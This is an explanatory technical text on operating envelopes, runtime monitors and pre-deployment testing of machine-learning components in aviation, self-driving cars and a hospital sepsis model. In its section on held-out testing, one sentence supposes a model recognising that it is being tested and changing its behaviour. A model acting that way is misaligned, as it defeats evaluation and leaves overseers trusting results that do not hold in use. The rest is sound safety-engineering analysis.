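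Aviation engineers already write down the conditions that an aircraft must cope with, which EASA's 2024 guidance calls the *operational domain*. The guidance reserves "operational design domain" for the machine-learning component, meaning the model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. The operational domain includes speed, weather and place. The operational design domain may need parameters that nobody would list for an aircraft, such as camera image brightness or blur from vibration.

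A model's operating envelope can be much narrower than that of the aircraft carrying it. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a detector that searches camera images for people on an air taxi's landing pad, since the landing must not begin if anyone is there. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) allowed the drone that stood in for the taxi heights up to 100 m, speeds up to 15 m/s and camera angles up to 45 degrees. They limited the model to heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and angles up to 10 degrees, based on the available training data and engineering judgment.

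Every landing includes the last 20 m of descent, which is inside the system's envelope but outside the model's. The model must therefore finish searching for people above that height, or something else must take over. EASA expects the model's ranges to be narrower than the system's in cases like this. In exceptional cases, it allows the model a wider range than the aircraft needs, because the extra data may improve the model.

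### Writing the envelope down

EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define these envelopes, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Together, the published methods suggest a rough order of work. Developers list the parameters, give each one a range, record which values are linked or cannot occur together, and work out how the conditions affect the model's input. Then they check that the data cover the resulting envelope and mark the regions where they lack evidence.

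In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort the parameters of the operating envelope into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature and rain. Operational parameters describe the aircraft itself, such as its altitude and pitch. System health parameters, which are easy to forget, record whether the model should still work after a fault such as a sensor failure.

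A list of operating conditions can also start from what could go wrong. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) trace why a self-parking car might fail to detect a pedestrian. They use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into smaller events, until they reach measurable conditions such as rain, fog, snow, lighting, sun angle, road surface and speed. The method can't guarantee a complete list, but a reviewer can examine the reason for each entry.

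Descriptive terms then need numerical limits. In this example, heavy rain means at least 0.77 cm per hour, and the thickest of five grades of fog means visibility below 60 m. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine the limits by fitting a decision tree to simulation runs, which produces rules for staying inside the envelope. The rules they print conflict. For the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, while another admits speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain figure is at most 1.84, so a car at 60 km/h in dry weather is both excluded and admitted. EASA asks subject experts to review the parameters, ranges and dependencies, and this case suggests that the review should include software-derived limits.

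The next step is to link the conditions to the image. For a camera pointing straight down, a person's apparent length is inversely proportional to the camera's height, so a person seen from 50 m spans 40% as many pixels as one seen from 20 m. Speed blurs the picture, and time of day changes its brightness. Image properties are useful because software can compute them directly, but they do not identify the cause. A dark picture may come from dusk, a shadow or a badly set exposure.

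### Sorting data by where they fall

Kaakai and colleagues use an aircraft's take-off to illustrate the envelope's boundaries. A machine-learning component handles speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so they limit the model itself to altitudes of 0 ft and above. The table sorts data by where it falls relative to the model's envelope.

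| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the envelope and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
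| Outlier | Outside the envelope | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | A data error that looks like a normal value | The same point, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the envelope as written, but outside it if the developers had included another parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

An input's category depends on the envelope. A take-off at −1,300 ft and Mach 0.4 is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component around it. The component therefore has to detect the input, keep it from the model and use another function. This lets a developer handle a region where the model's reliability is unknown without shrinking the envelope of the whole system.

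An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the envelope. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed a limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the developers meant to include them, the limit should have been about 0.5, and the model needs data for the extra region. If they didn't, the aircraft's operating rules should exclude cargo flights.

Novelties are harder to handle. Temperature changes the speed of sound and therefore the Mach number, but the envelope in the example lists only speed and altitude. In warm air the model may respond to Mach 0.3 as though the speed were Mach 0.225, even though speed and altitude both look normal. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect such data, because developers who knew how to detect them would have included the missing parameter. This is true of a monitor that checks only the listed parameters, but an OOD detector that examines the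 whole image might still catch an unlisted condition, and a check on the model's output might catch its effect. The painted cross on a closed runway is also a novelty if nobody thought to list runway closures.

### Covering combinations as well as ranges

EASA asks for test data that cover the whole envelope but doesn't specify how developers should demonstrate this coverage. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing each parameter into intervals, or *bins*, and checking every combination of bins. The paper applies this method to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder.

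Five variables describe an encounter. The researchers divided the height difference into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. The system's previous advice can take nine values. The number of combinations is

$$100\times 32\times 32\times 60\times 9 = 55{,}296{,}000.$$

They then set two variables aside. The intruder flew level in all their scenarios, and they treated the previous advice as a way to keep advice steady, unrelated to the geometry of the encounter. That left $100\times 32\times 60 = 192{,}000$ combinations.

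Testing could cover each of those three variables separately with only 100 well-chosen encounters, because each encounter fills one bin of every variable and no variable has more than 100 bins. A developer could then truthfully report tests at every height difference, vertical speed and time to closest approach after trying about 0.05% of the combinations. The gap widens with every added parameter. Ten tests can separately cover ten parameters of ten bins each, but those parameters have ten billion combinations.

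Some combinations don't need testing because they cannot lead to a collision. If closest approach is $\tau$ seconds away, the largest height difference $h$ from which the aircraft could still come too close is

$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\; 100+\tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)\ \text{ft}.$$

Here 100 ft is the separation that counts as a near collision, 3,200 ft per minute is the fastest climb or descent, and 1,500 ft is the limit of the envelope. With ten seconds left, only height differences up to about 633 ft matter, but with 26 seconds or more left, the whole range matters. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. Together the two rules reduced the 192,000 combinations to 76,416.

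The team then checked 1.97 million recorded states from earlier simulations. These covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%, and 2,001 of the 76,416 that mattered, or 2.6%. Low coverage is unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations for it, but the result shows that a dataset's size is poor evidence of its completeness. The method also lists the empty combinations, which developers can turn into new tests.

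The reductions should be checked as carefully as the coverage figure. Setting two variables aside removed 99.7% of the original combinations, far more than the physical rules did, and the remaining set no longer covers intruders that climb or descend. The rule about aircraft moving apart seems to remove too much. For example, it discards a case in which the aircraft is 50 ft below a level intruder and descending at 300 ft per minute, with five seconds to closest approach. The aircraft will then be 75 ft below the intruder, which still counts as a near collision.

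Stefani and colleagues say that coverage is necessary but not sufficient. A single encounter fills a bin regardless of what advice the system gave. Every bin also counts equally, so developers may spend much of their effort on combinations that rarely occur. They could drop the least likely combinations if the regulator agreed.

### Deriving an envelope from data

Sometimes nobody can write the envelope down, because the parameters depend on each other in complicated ways or because the system is old and its documentation incomplete. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to build the envelope from records of past operation. Each recorded state $x_i$ contributes a value

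$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac12 (x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right),$$

which is 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 as a new state $x$ moves away from it. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets how quickly it falls. The method takes it from the typical spacing of the records and makes it narrower around isolated ones. A second formula combines the contributions:

$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_i\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big).$$

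If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, then $\alpha(x)=1-0.4\times 0.5=0.8$. A state belongs to the envelope if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developers hold back some of the records and choose a value that excludes at most an agreed share of those records, such as 10%. If they also have examples of states that should lie outside the envelope, the method narrows the contributions of nearby records until those states score low enough.

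A simpler approach is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records, but this also includes any gaps among them. When the researchers removed a region from the records of a vertical collision-avoidance system, the hull still accepted 54.7% of test points in that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they supplied examples from the region as states to exclude.

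They also compared the derived envelopes with known ones for vertical and horizontal collision avoidance, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known envelope. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of held-back records, the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the known vertical envelope and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of either envelope.

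The approach therefore assumes that past operation is a good guide to intended operation. Christensen and colleagues point out that the derived envelope shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes harmless ones that never occurred. The 10% figure holds only if future states resemble the held-back ones. The method also uses only the quantities someone chose to record, so it can't discover the missing temperature in the take-off example.

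In effect, this is an OOD detector that works on a handful of named measurements instead of thousands of pixels or features. Covering so few dimensions takes far fewer examples, and an engineer can read a rejected state as a height, a speed and a time. But in a five-dimensional test with sparse data, the size of the derived region depended heavily on one setting of the method.

### An envelope monitor in flight

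Torens and colleagues tested envelope monitoring on a real aircraft using DLR's person detector. In October 2022 they flew a six-rotor drone over an airfield near Cochstedt, Germany, with mannequins in place of people. The detector was a small neural network they had trained on a public dataset of aerial images and on images from their own earlier flights.

Four sub-monitors checked the envelope. The height monitor needed an elevation map, because satellite positioning gives altitude relative to a model of the Earth's surface, but the detector depends on height above the ground. Two others checked speed and camera angle against fixed limits. The last compared the drone's position with four overlapping zones, to keep the background to the plain airfield the team expected. A separate OOD monitor measured the same four image properties as the one in the runway system. The design included a switch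 to trust the detector's output only if the envelope and OOD checks both passed.

The team flew the same route twelve times and broke the model's limits on purpose.

| Flight | Height | Speed | Camera | Within the model's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Yes, at the lower limit |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No, too fast |
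| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No, too high |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | No, too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45 degrees | No, wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | No, too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, tape over the lens | Yes, but the image was blurred |

The team chose 587 of the flights' 6,993 images at random and marked 684 objects in them by hand. Across all 587 images, the detector's *precision*, the share of its boxes that matched a marked object, was 0.74. Its *recall*, the share of marked objects that it found, was 0.51. When the team kept only the images taken within the limits on height, speed and angle, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

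Most of that improvement comes from missing fewer people, the error that matters most before a landing. The size of the gain depends on the flight plan, however. Half of the twelve flights broke a limit, and a drone in ordinary service would presumably do so much less often, so the monitor would improve its average results by less. The figures also don't show how many correct detections the monitor would have discarded. Even inside the envelope, the detector missed 13% of the marked objects, and no check on height, speed or angle could have prevented those misses.

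The twelfth flight tested a fault that the envelope monitor could not detect. Three layers of transparent tape blurred the lens while height, speed and angle stayed within limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure dropped sharply. Its highest value with the tape was 0.01 and its lowest value on the normal flights was 0.1, so any threshold between the two would have separated the groups perfectly. This is encouraging for detecting a badly obscured lens, but the flight tested only one strong, artificial fault. Slight blur would presumably be harder to distinguish from a normal picture of bare concrete.

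Torens and colleagues obtained these results after the flights, using recorded images. They had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot and left out the independent hardware that certification would require.

### Do human categories describe what a network finds hard?

Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that an envelope defined in human terms, such as rain, fog and height, can mislead developers because a neural network receives arrays of numbers. Their example is street art that a widely used detector labelled as a bus, even though an ordinary street in good light would satisfy almost any envelope for a car. They also point to the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car failed to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and lost the record of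 their movement.

On this view, tightening the envelope or collecting more data closes a few gaps and may create false confidence. Ryan and McDermid would start with a human description, then probe the trained model to find where it works. Engineers would translate the gaps back into real-world terms and look for a remedy elsewhere in the system. They would retrain only if a gap was serious and had no better remedy, since retraining can open new gaps. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. They are looking for something close to the model scope, which nobody can map in full.

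An envelope records a decision about where to use the model, and people have to be able to follow it. A pilot can obey an instruction not to rely on the detector below 20 m, but not one that refers to a region of the network's feature space. The instruction also has to stay the same when developers retrain the network, even if the new version makes errors under different conditions.

Categories defined by people can also reflect how difficult an input is for a model, at least when there is a physical reason for the link. Height, speed and camera angle change how large, sharp and familiar a person looks, and in DLR's tests they made the difference between detecting half of the targets and detecting 87%. Rain is less closely linked to difficulty, because a downpour may leave the picture readable while a thin film of water on the runway produces reflections that cause the network to make errors.

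The objection is strongest where the envelope serves as evidence that the model is correct. The chosen parameters did not explain the 13% that DLR's detector missed within its limits. Developers can look for what those errors have in common and, if it is measurable, add it to the envelope, as Kaakai and colleagues recommend for novelties. Otherwise, they need more testing or a monitor for that particular failure.

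### Conditions that nobody can measure in operation

An envelope monitor can enforce only what the system can sense. Torens, Gupta and colleagues point out that a developer can easily write "cobblestones" into an envelope, but a sensor may not be able to tell cobblestones from concrete. Cloudiness and "urban environment" are similarly hard to detect. Sometimes a rule can make a term measurable, for instance by defining light rain through droplet size and rainfall rate. In other cases the aircraft needs outside information such as a weather report, which may be out of date or describe a different place.

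Even a simple quantity such as height may need converting before a monitor can check it. In one example, the envelope gave height in metres above the ground, but the drone's log recorded it in millimetres above sea level. The limits of 20 and 50 m became 200 and 230 in the finished monitor, which fits ground about 180 m above sea level. A wrong offset would shift the whole envelope without triggering an alarm, and the offset would have to change at an airfield with a different elevation.

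*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a monitor that can compensate for some missing measurements. It learns to predict, from a sequence of the system's observations, whether the system is about to leave its operating envelope. The monitor is also a learned component and its predictions can be wrong, so it needs separate testing.

Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the machine-learning component cannot be used safely if no sensor or substitute exists for a condition, or if the sensor has failed. A pilot or operator can sometimes check the condition instead, though this adds to their workload. Manual checks are reasonable for something that stays the same throughout a flight, such as the choice of airport, but much less reliable for a bank of fog that drifts across the runway during the approach.

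## What can testing before deployment establish?

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which a model should work. To find out how often it does, developers set aside some labelled examples before training, run the trained model on them and count the errors. The error rate on this *held-out* set estimates the error rate in use if the test inputs are drawn independently of one another and from the same distribution as the inputs in operation.

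The first assumption often fails. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), say that most developers only compute accuracy on held-out data, which generally lacks the variety of real use. They cite a system for finding bowel polyps that detected far fewer when the hospital or the lighting changed. The assumption would also fail if a model recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour.

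Independence is easy to lose without noticing. A camera on a landing aircraft takes many nearly identical pictures. If developers shuffle all the frames and hold out a fifth of them, almost every test frame has a near twin in the training set, and the network can get it right by remembering the twin. This is called *leakage*. Suppose a network is right on 99% of frames with a twin and 90% of frames from approaches it has never seen. If 95% of the test frames have a twin, the score is

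$$0.95\times 99\% + 0.05\times 90\% \approx 98.6\%,$$

although the network will be wrong on one frame in ten when it flies a new approach. The cure is to hold out whole approaches, or whole airports if the aircraft will visit new ones. Leakage can also lower a score, as it did for the document detector that Balachandran examined, because the benchmark counted familiar memos as unfamiliar.

Near-identical samples also make a test smaller than it looks. For $n$ frames in groups of $m$, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative:

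$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on two frames from the same group. With 100 frames from each of 100 approaches and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames are worth about 198.

### How low a failure rate can a test show?

Suppose a model fails on each input with probability $p$. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent inputs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

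$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the network got all 10,000 frames above right, they would support an upper limit of only about 1.5% on the failure rate, because they count as 198 trials.

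A single failure raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,400. If the developers respond by retraining, they have a different model and should restart the count. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. To have a good chance of passing, a model therefore needs a failure rate much lower than the one the developers want to claim.

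For many image-recognition tasks, 30,000 trials is feasible, though someone has to label the images. But showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to log that many.

Butler and Finelli, then at NASA, made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

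Butler and Finelli also considered running tests faster than real time, which helps a great deal for slow systems. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a month, the expected testing time is 16 days. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, which brings the expected time back to over a million years. Neural networks are easier to test quickly because developers can run thousands of copies at once on stored images. However, they would need an enormous supply of new, independent images with known correct answers, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it.

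Developers could also extrapolate from a program's improvement during development. In one reanalysed experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once they had removed the 23rd bug, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining to remove one error can introduce others.

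Testing two safeguards separately does not establish how often they fail together, because their failures may not be independent. Two safeguards that each fail once in 30,000 times, a rate that testing can establish, would fail together about once in a billion times if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could rely on independence between programs that separate teams had written to do the same job. They concluded that no feasible experiment could confirm it at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it were too weak to justify assuming it.

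Official guidance is similarly cautious. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. This is reasonable because a test can reveal that a system is much worse than its target even if no test could show that it meets the target.

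These calculations assume that nobody knew anything about the system before testing. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. On this view, we should ask how much a test adds to that confidence. Suppose a system fails either once in a million trials or once in a thousand, and engineers think the worse rate has a 10% chance of being true. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that chance falls to about 0.6%. If they had started at 50%, it would fall only to about 5%. The same test can therefore justify quite different conclusions depending on the engineers' starting estimate, so they need to justify that estimate. The researcher agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

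### How much driving is enough?

Car developers have an easier target than aircraft makers, because they can compare their vehicles with human drivers. In 2013, US drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence.

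| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

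The first figure follows from the same formula, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The last row also assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety before release through road tests alone, and suggested supplementing them with simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies.

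A decade later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly driven the 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its fleet is much larger than the 100 cars in the calculation, and it drove most of those miles with paying passengers, so most of the evidence came after release. The distance does not yet establish the claim about deaths, which requires 275 million miles without one. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone.

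The evidence is strong for less severe outcomes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Confirming differences this large takes far fewer miles than confirming the 20% improvement in the table.

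The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three cities because it recorded none there. The formula for a clean run shows how much evidence each zero provides.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes | 95% upper limit, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
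| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The upper limit is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, where average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. The zero counts may also slightly understate serious crashes, since the company counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

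An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. It compared crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Companies report scrapes that human drivers don't, so the researchers had to read the crash reports one by one to make the comparison fair. Fewer than a quarter of the crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough to count.

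The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. This is a fair objection to the injury figures, but Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the seat.

A more serious limitation is that the totals combine many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because each version alone would have too few miles. Pooling is sensible for measuring the effect of the service so far, but the formula assumes the same failure rate for all versions. If the newest version has a new fault, hundreds of millions of miles driven with earlier versions provide little evidence about it.

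### What does an average hide?

A single score also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. The invented figures below describe a runway detector that draws the right box in 98.7% of its test images.

| Condition | Test images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun overhead | 7,000 | 35 | 0.5% |
| Sun behind the aircraft | 2,500 | 25 | 1.0% |
| Low sun ahead | 480 | 72 | 15% |
| Snow beside the runway | 20 | 0 | 0% |
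| All | 10,000 | 132 | 1.3% |

More than half the errors come from the 5% of images with a low sun ahead. If $w_c$ is the share of operation under condition $c$ and $r_c$ the error rate there, the error rate in service is

$$r=\sum_c w_c\, r_c .$$

At an airport where 60% of landings face a low sun and the rest have the sun overhead, the error rate would be $0.6\times 15\%+0.4\times 0.5\%=9.2\%$, seven times the test result. All of the images from these landings could be inside the operating envelope and similar to the training images, so an envelope check and an OOD detector might both accept them.

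The snow row has the opposite problem, because 20 images without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. Making a separate claim for each condition therefore requires many more trials. To show at most one failure in 10,000 in each of ten conditions, developers would need 300,000 failure-free trials instead of 30,000.

Small groups can also look bad by chance. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure was based on about 555,000 miles. At the study's average human rate, only about two crashes would be expected over that distance, so one more or one fewer would change the result substantially. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 21 million miles in Austin. The two studies count different kinds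 of crash, but the early Austin figure was probably noise.

The weak condition in Waymo's record turned out to be freeway driving. Both sets of crash statistics exclude freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because they had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. It had paused its freeway service in May to work on the problem.

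The correction did not prevent further failures. In November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the ban will last until there is enough evidence that the cars can drive there safely, including around construction zones and emergency vehicles.

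Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101, so even a crash count that included freeways would have missed these events. The low crash rate on city streets remains good evidence about driving there, but it provided almost no evidence about how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane. Developers could learn that only by testing closed lanes separately and counting wrong entries as failures.

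### Searching for failures

A random sample won't contain every rare condition, so rigorous testing also deliberately searches for failures. In one common method, testers take images that the model gets right, add blur, noise or brightness in increasing steps, and measure the accuracy at each step. In Guérin and colleagues' brightening test, for instance, a developer who needed 75% accuracy could allow the first step, where the network still reached 80%, and reject anything brighter. A test with a single strong fault, such as the taped lens on DLR's drone, cannot show how severe the fault can get before accuracy falls too low.

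Graded tests measure only the kinds of damage that their designers thought to include. A model's resistance to artificial blur may also be a poor guide to how well it handles images from a wet lens, which smears some parts of a picture and leaves others sharp.

Simulation can vary the whole scene. A tester could gradually lower the sun in a simulated approach, keeping each change that makes the predicted runway box less accurate, until its overlap with the true box falls below the required 70%. Further runs under similar conditions show whether the model fails on one odd image or on every landing into the sun. This search finds failures far faster than random sampling, but because it selects inputs that are likely to fail, its failure rate does not estimate the error rate in service.

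Testers of ordinary software often feed a program large numbers of random inputs, a method called *fuzzing*. This works badly for images, because random pixels almost never look like a runway. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that generating test images as varied as those in real use would require a model of what real images can look like, and that building one is as hard as training a network that never goes wrong. Simulators avoid part of this difficulty by generating images from geometry and light. But Bougacha and colleagues found that simulators have their own peculiarities, so good results in simulation need to be confirmed with some real images.

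Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because there are still too few road miles to measure them directly. But the scenarios all came from human mistakes, so they would not necessarily include mistakes peculiar to a machine, such as three cars from one fleet entering the same closed lane.

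When a search finds a weakness, the remedy depends on the cause. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) distinguish three causes: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training data may be too small or unbalanced a sample, or the training procedure may have settled on a poor solution. More pictures of a low sun would help in the second case but perhaps not in the others. A held-out score measures the combined effect of all three, so it cannot identify which one is responsible.

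### Testing the monitors

The monitors need testing too. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues consider them easier to test than the model, because a monitor only accepts or rejects. Their example is to alter some images and check whether a detector flags them. This shows whether the detector responds to the alteration, but not whether it catches the model's errors.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of the model's errors that it fails to reject. The more accurate the model, the harder this rate is to estimate, because a test produces fewer errors. A network with a 1% error rate makes about 100 errors on 10,000 images. If the monitor rejects all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3%. If the network's error rate is one in 10,000, the same test produces about one error, which is too few for a useful estimate.

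Developers can produce more errors for testing a monitor by corrupting the inputs or searching for failures, but a monitor that detects these errors well may do worse on errors that occur in ordinary images. False alarms are easier to measure than missed errors because every correct output can be used to check for them.

### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

*External validation* means testing a model on data from places that had no part in developing it. A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why this matters. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100.

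External tests then gave worse and uneven results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons for the gap between the company's test results and the outside ones. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by repeating what the staff knew. This is also a form of leakage, because the input contained information about the answer. The developers also used an outcome that did not match the clinical definition of sepsis, and the model did not generalise well between hospitals. According to *Performance of a Sepsis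 Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the model applied one fixed formula everywhere.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Both versions scored the same patients every 15 minutes, but only the second sent alerts to staff. The second version did better at all four sites, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The second version's results agree well with the 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests.

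The researchers then chose, at each site, the alert threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check for each case within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

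Even with an AUROC of 0.92, four in five flagged patients at MetroHealth did not develop sepsis, because only about 2% of patients there did. The results in the last row are worse because the test is stricter. In the first three rows, a patient counts as caught if any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began, however early, and a typical patient in Michigan had 93 scores. In the last row, each score is judged separately and counts as right only if sepsis followed within four hours. Nurses deciding whether to respond to an alert would probably find the last row more relevant than the AUROC.

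The test also left out some of the fastest cases. The model is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally and to suppress repeated alerts. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

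### What the other layers need from testing

Testing should give monitor designers a list of failure modes, each specific enough to design a monitor for. "Poor on freeways" is too vague, but "enters a lane closed by cones" describes an event that a separate check on the planned route might detect. The list should record how often each failure occurred and how long it lasted, because an error in a single frame needs a different check from one that persists throughout an approach.

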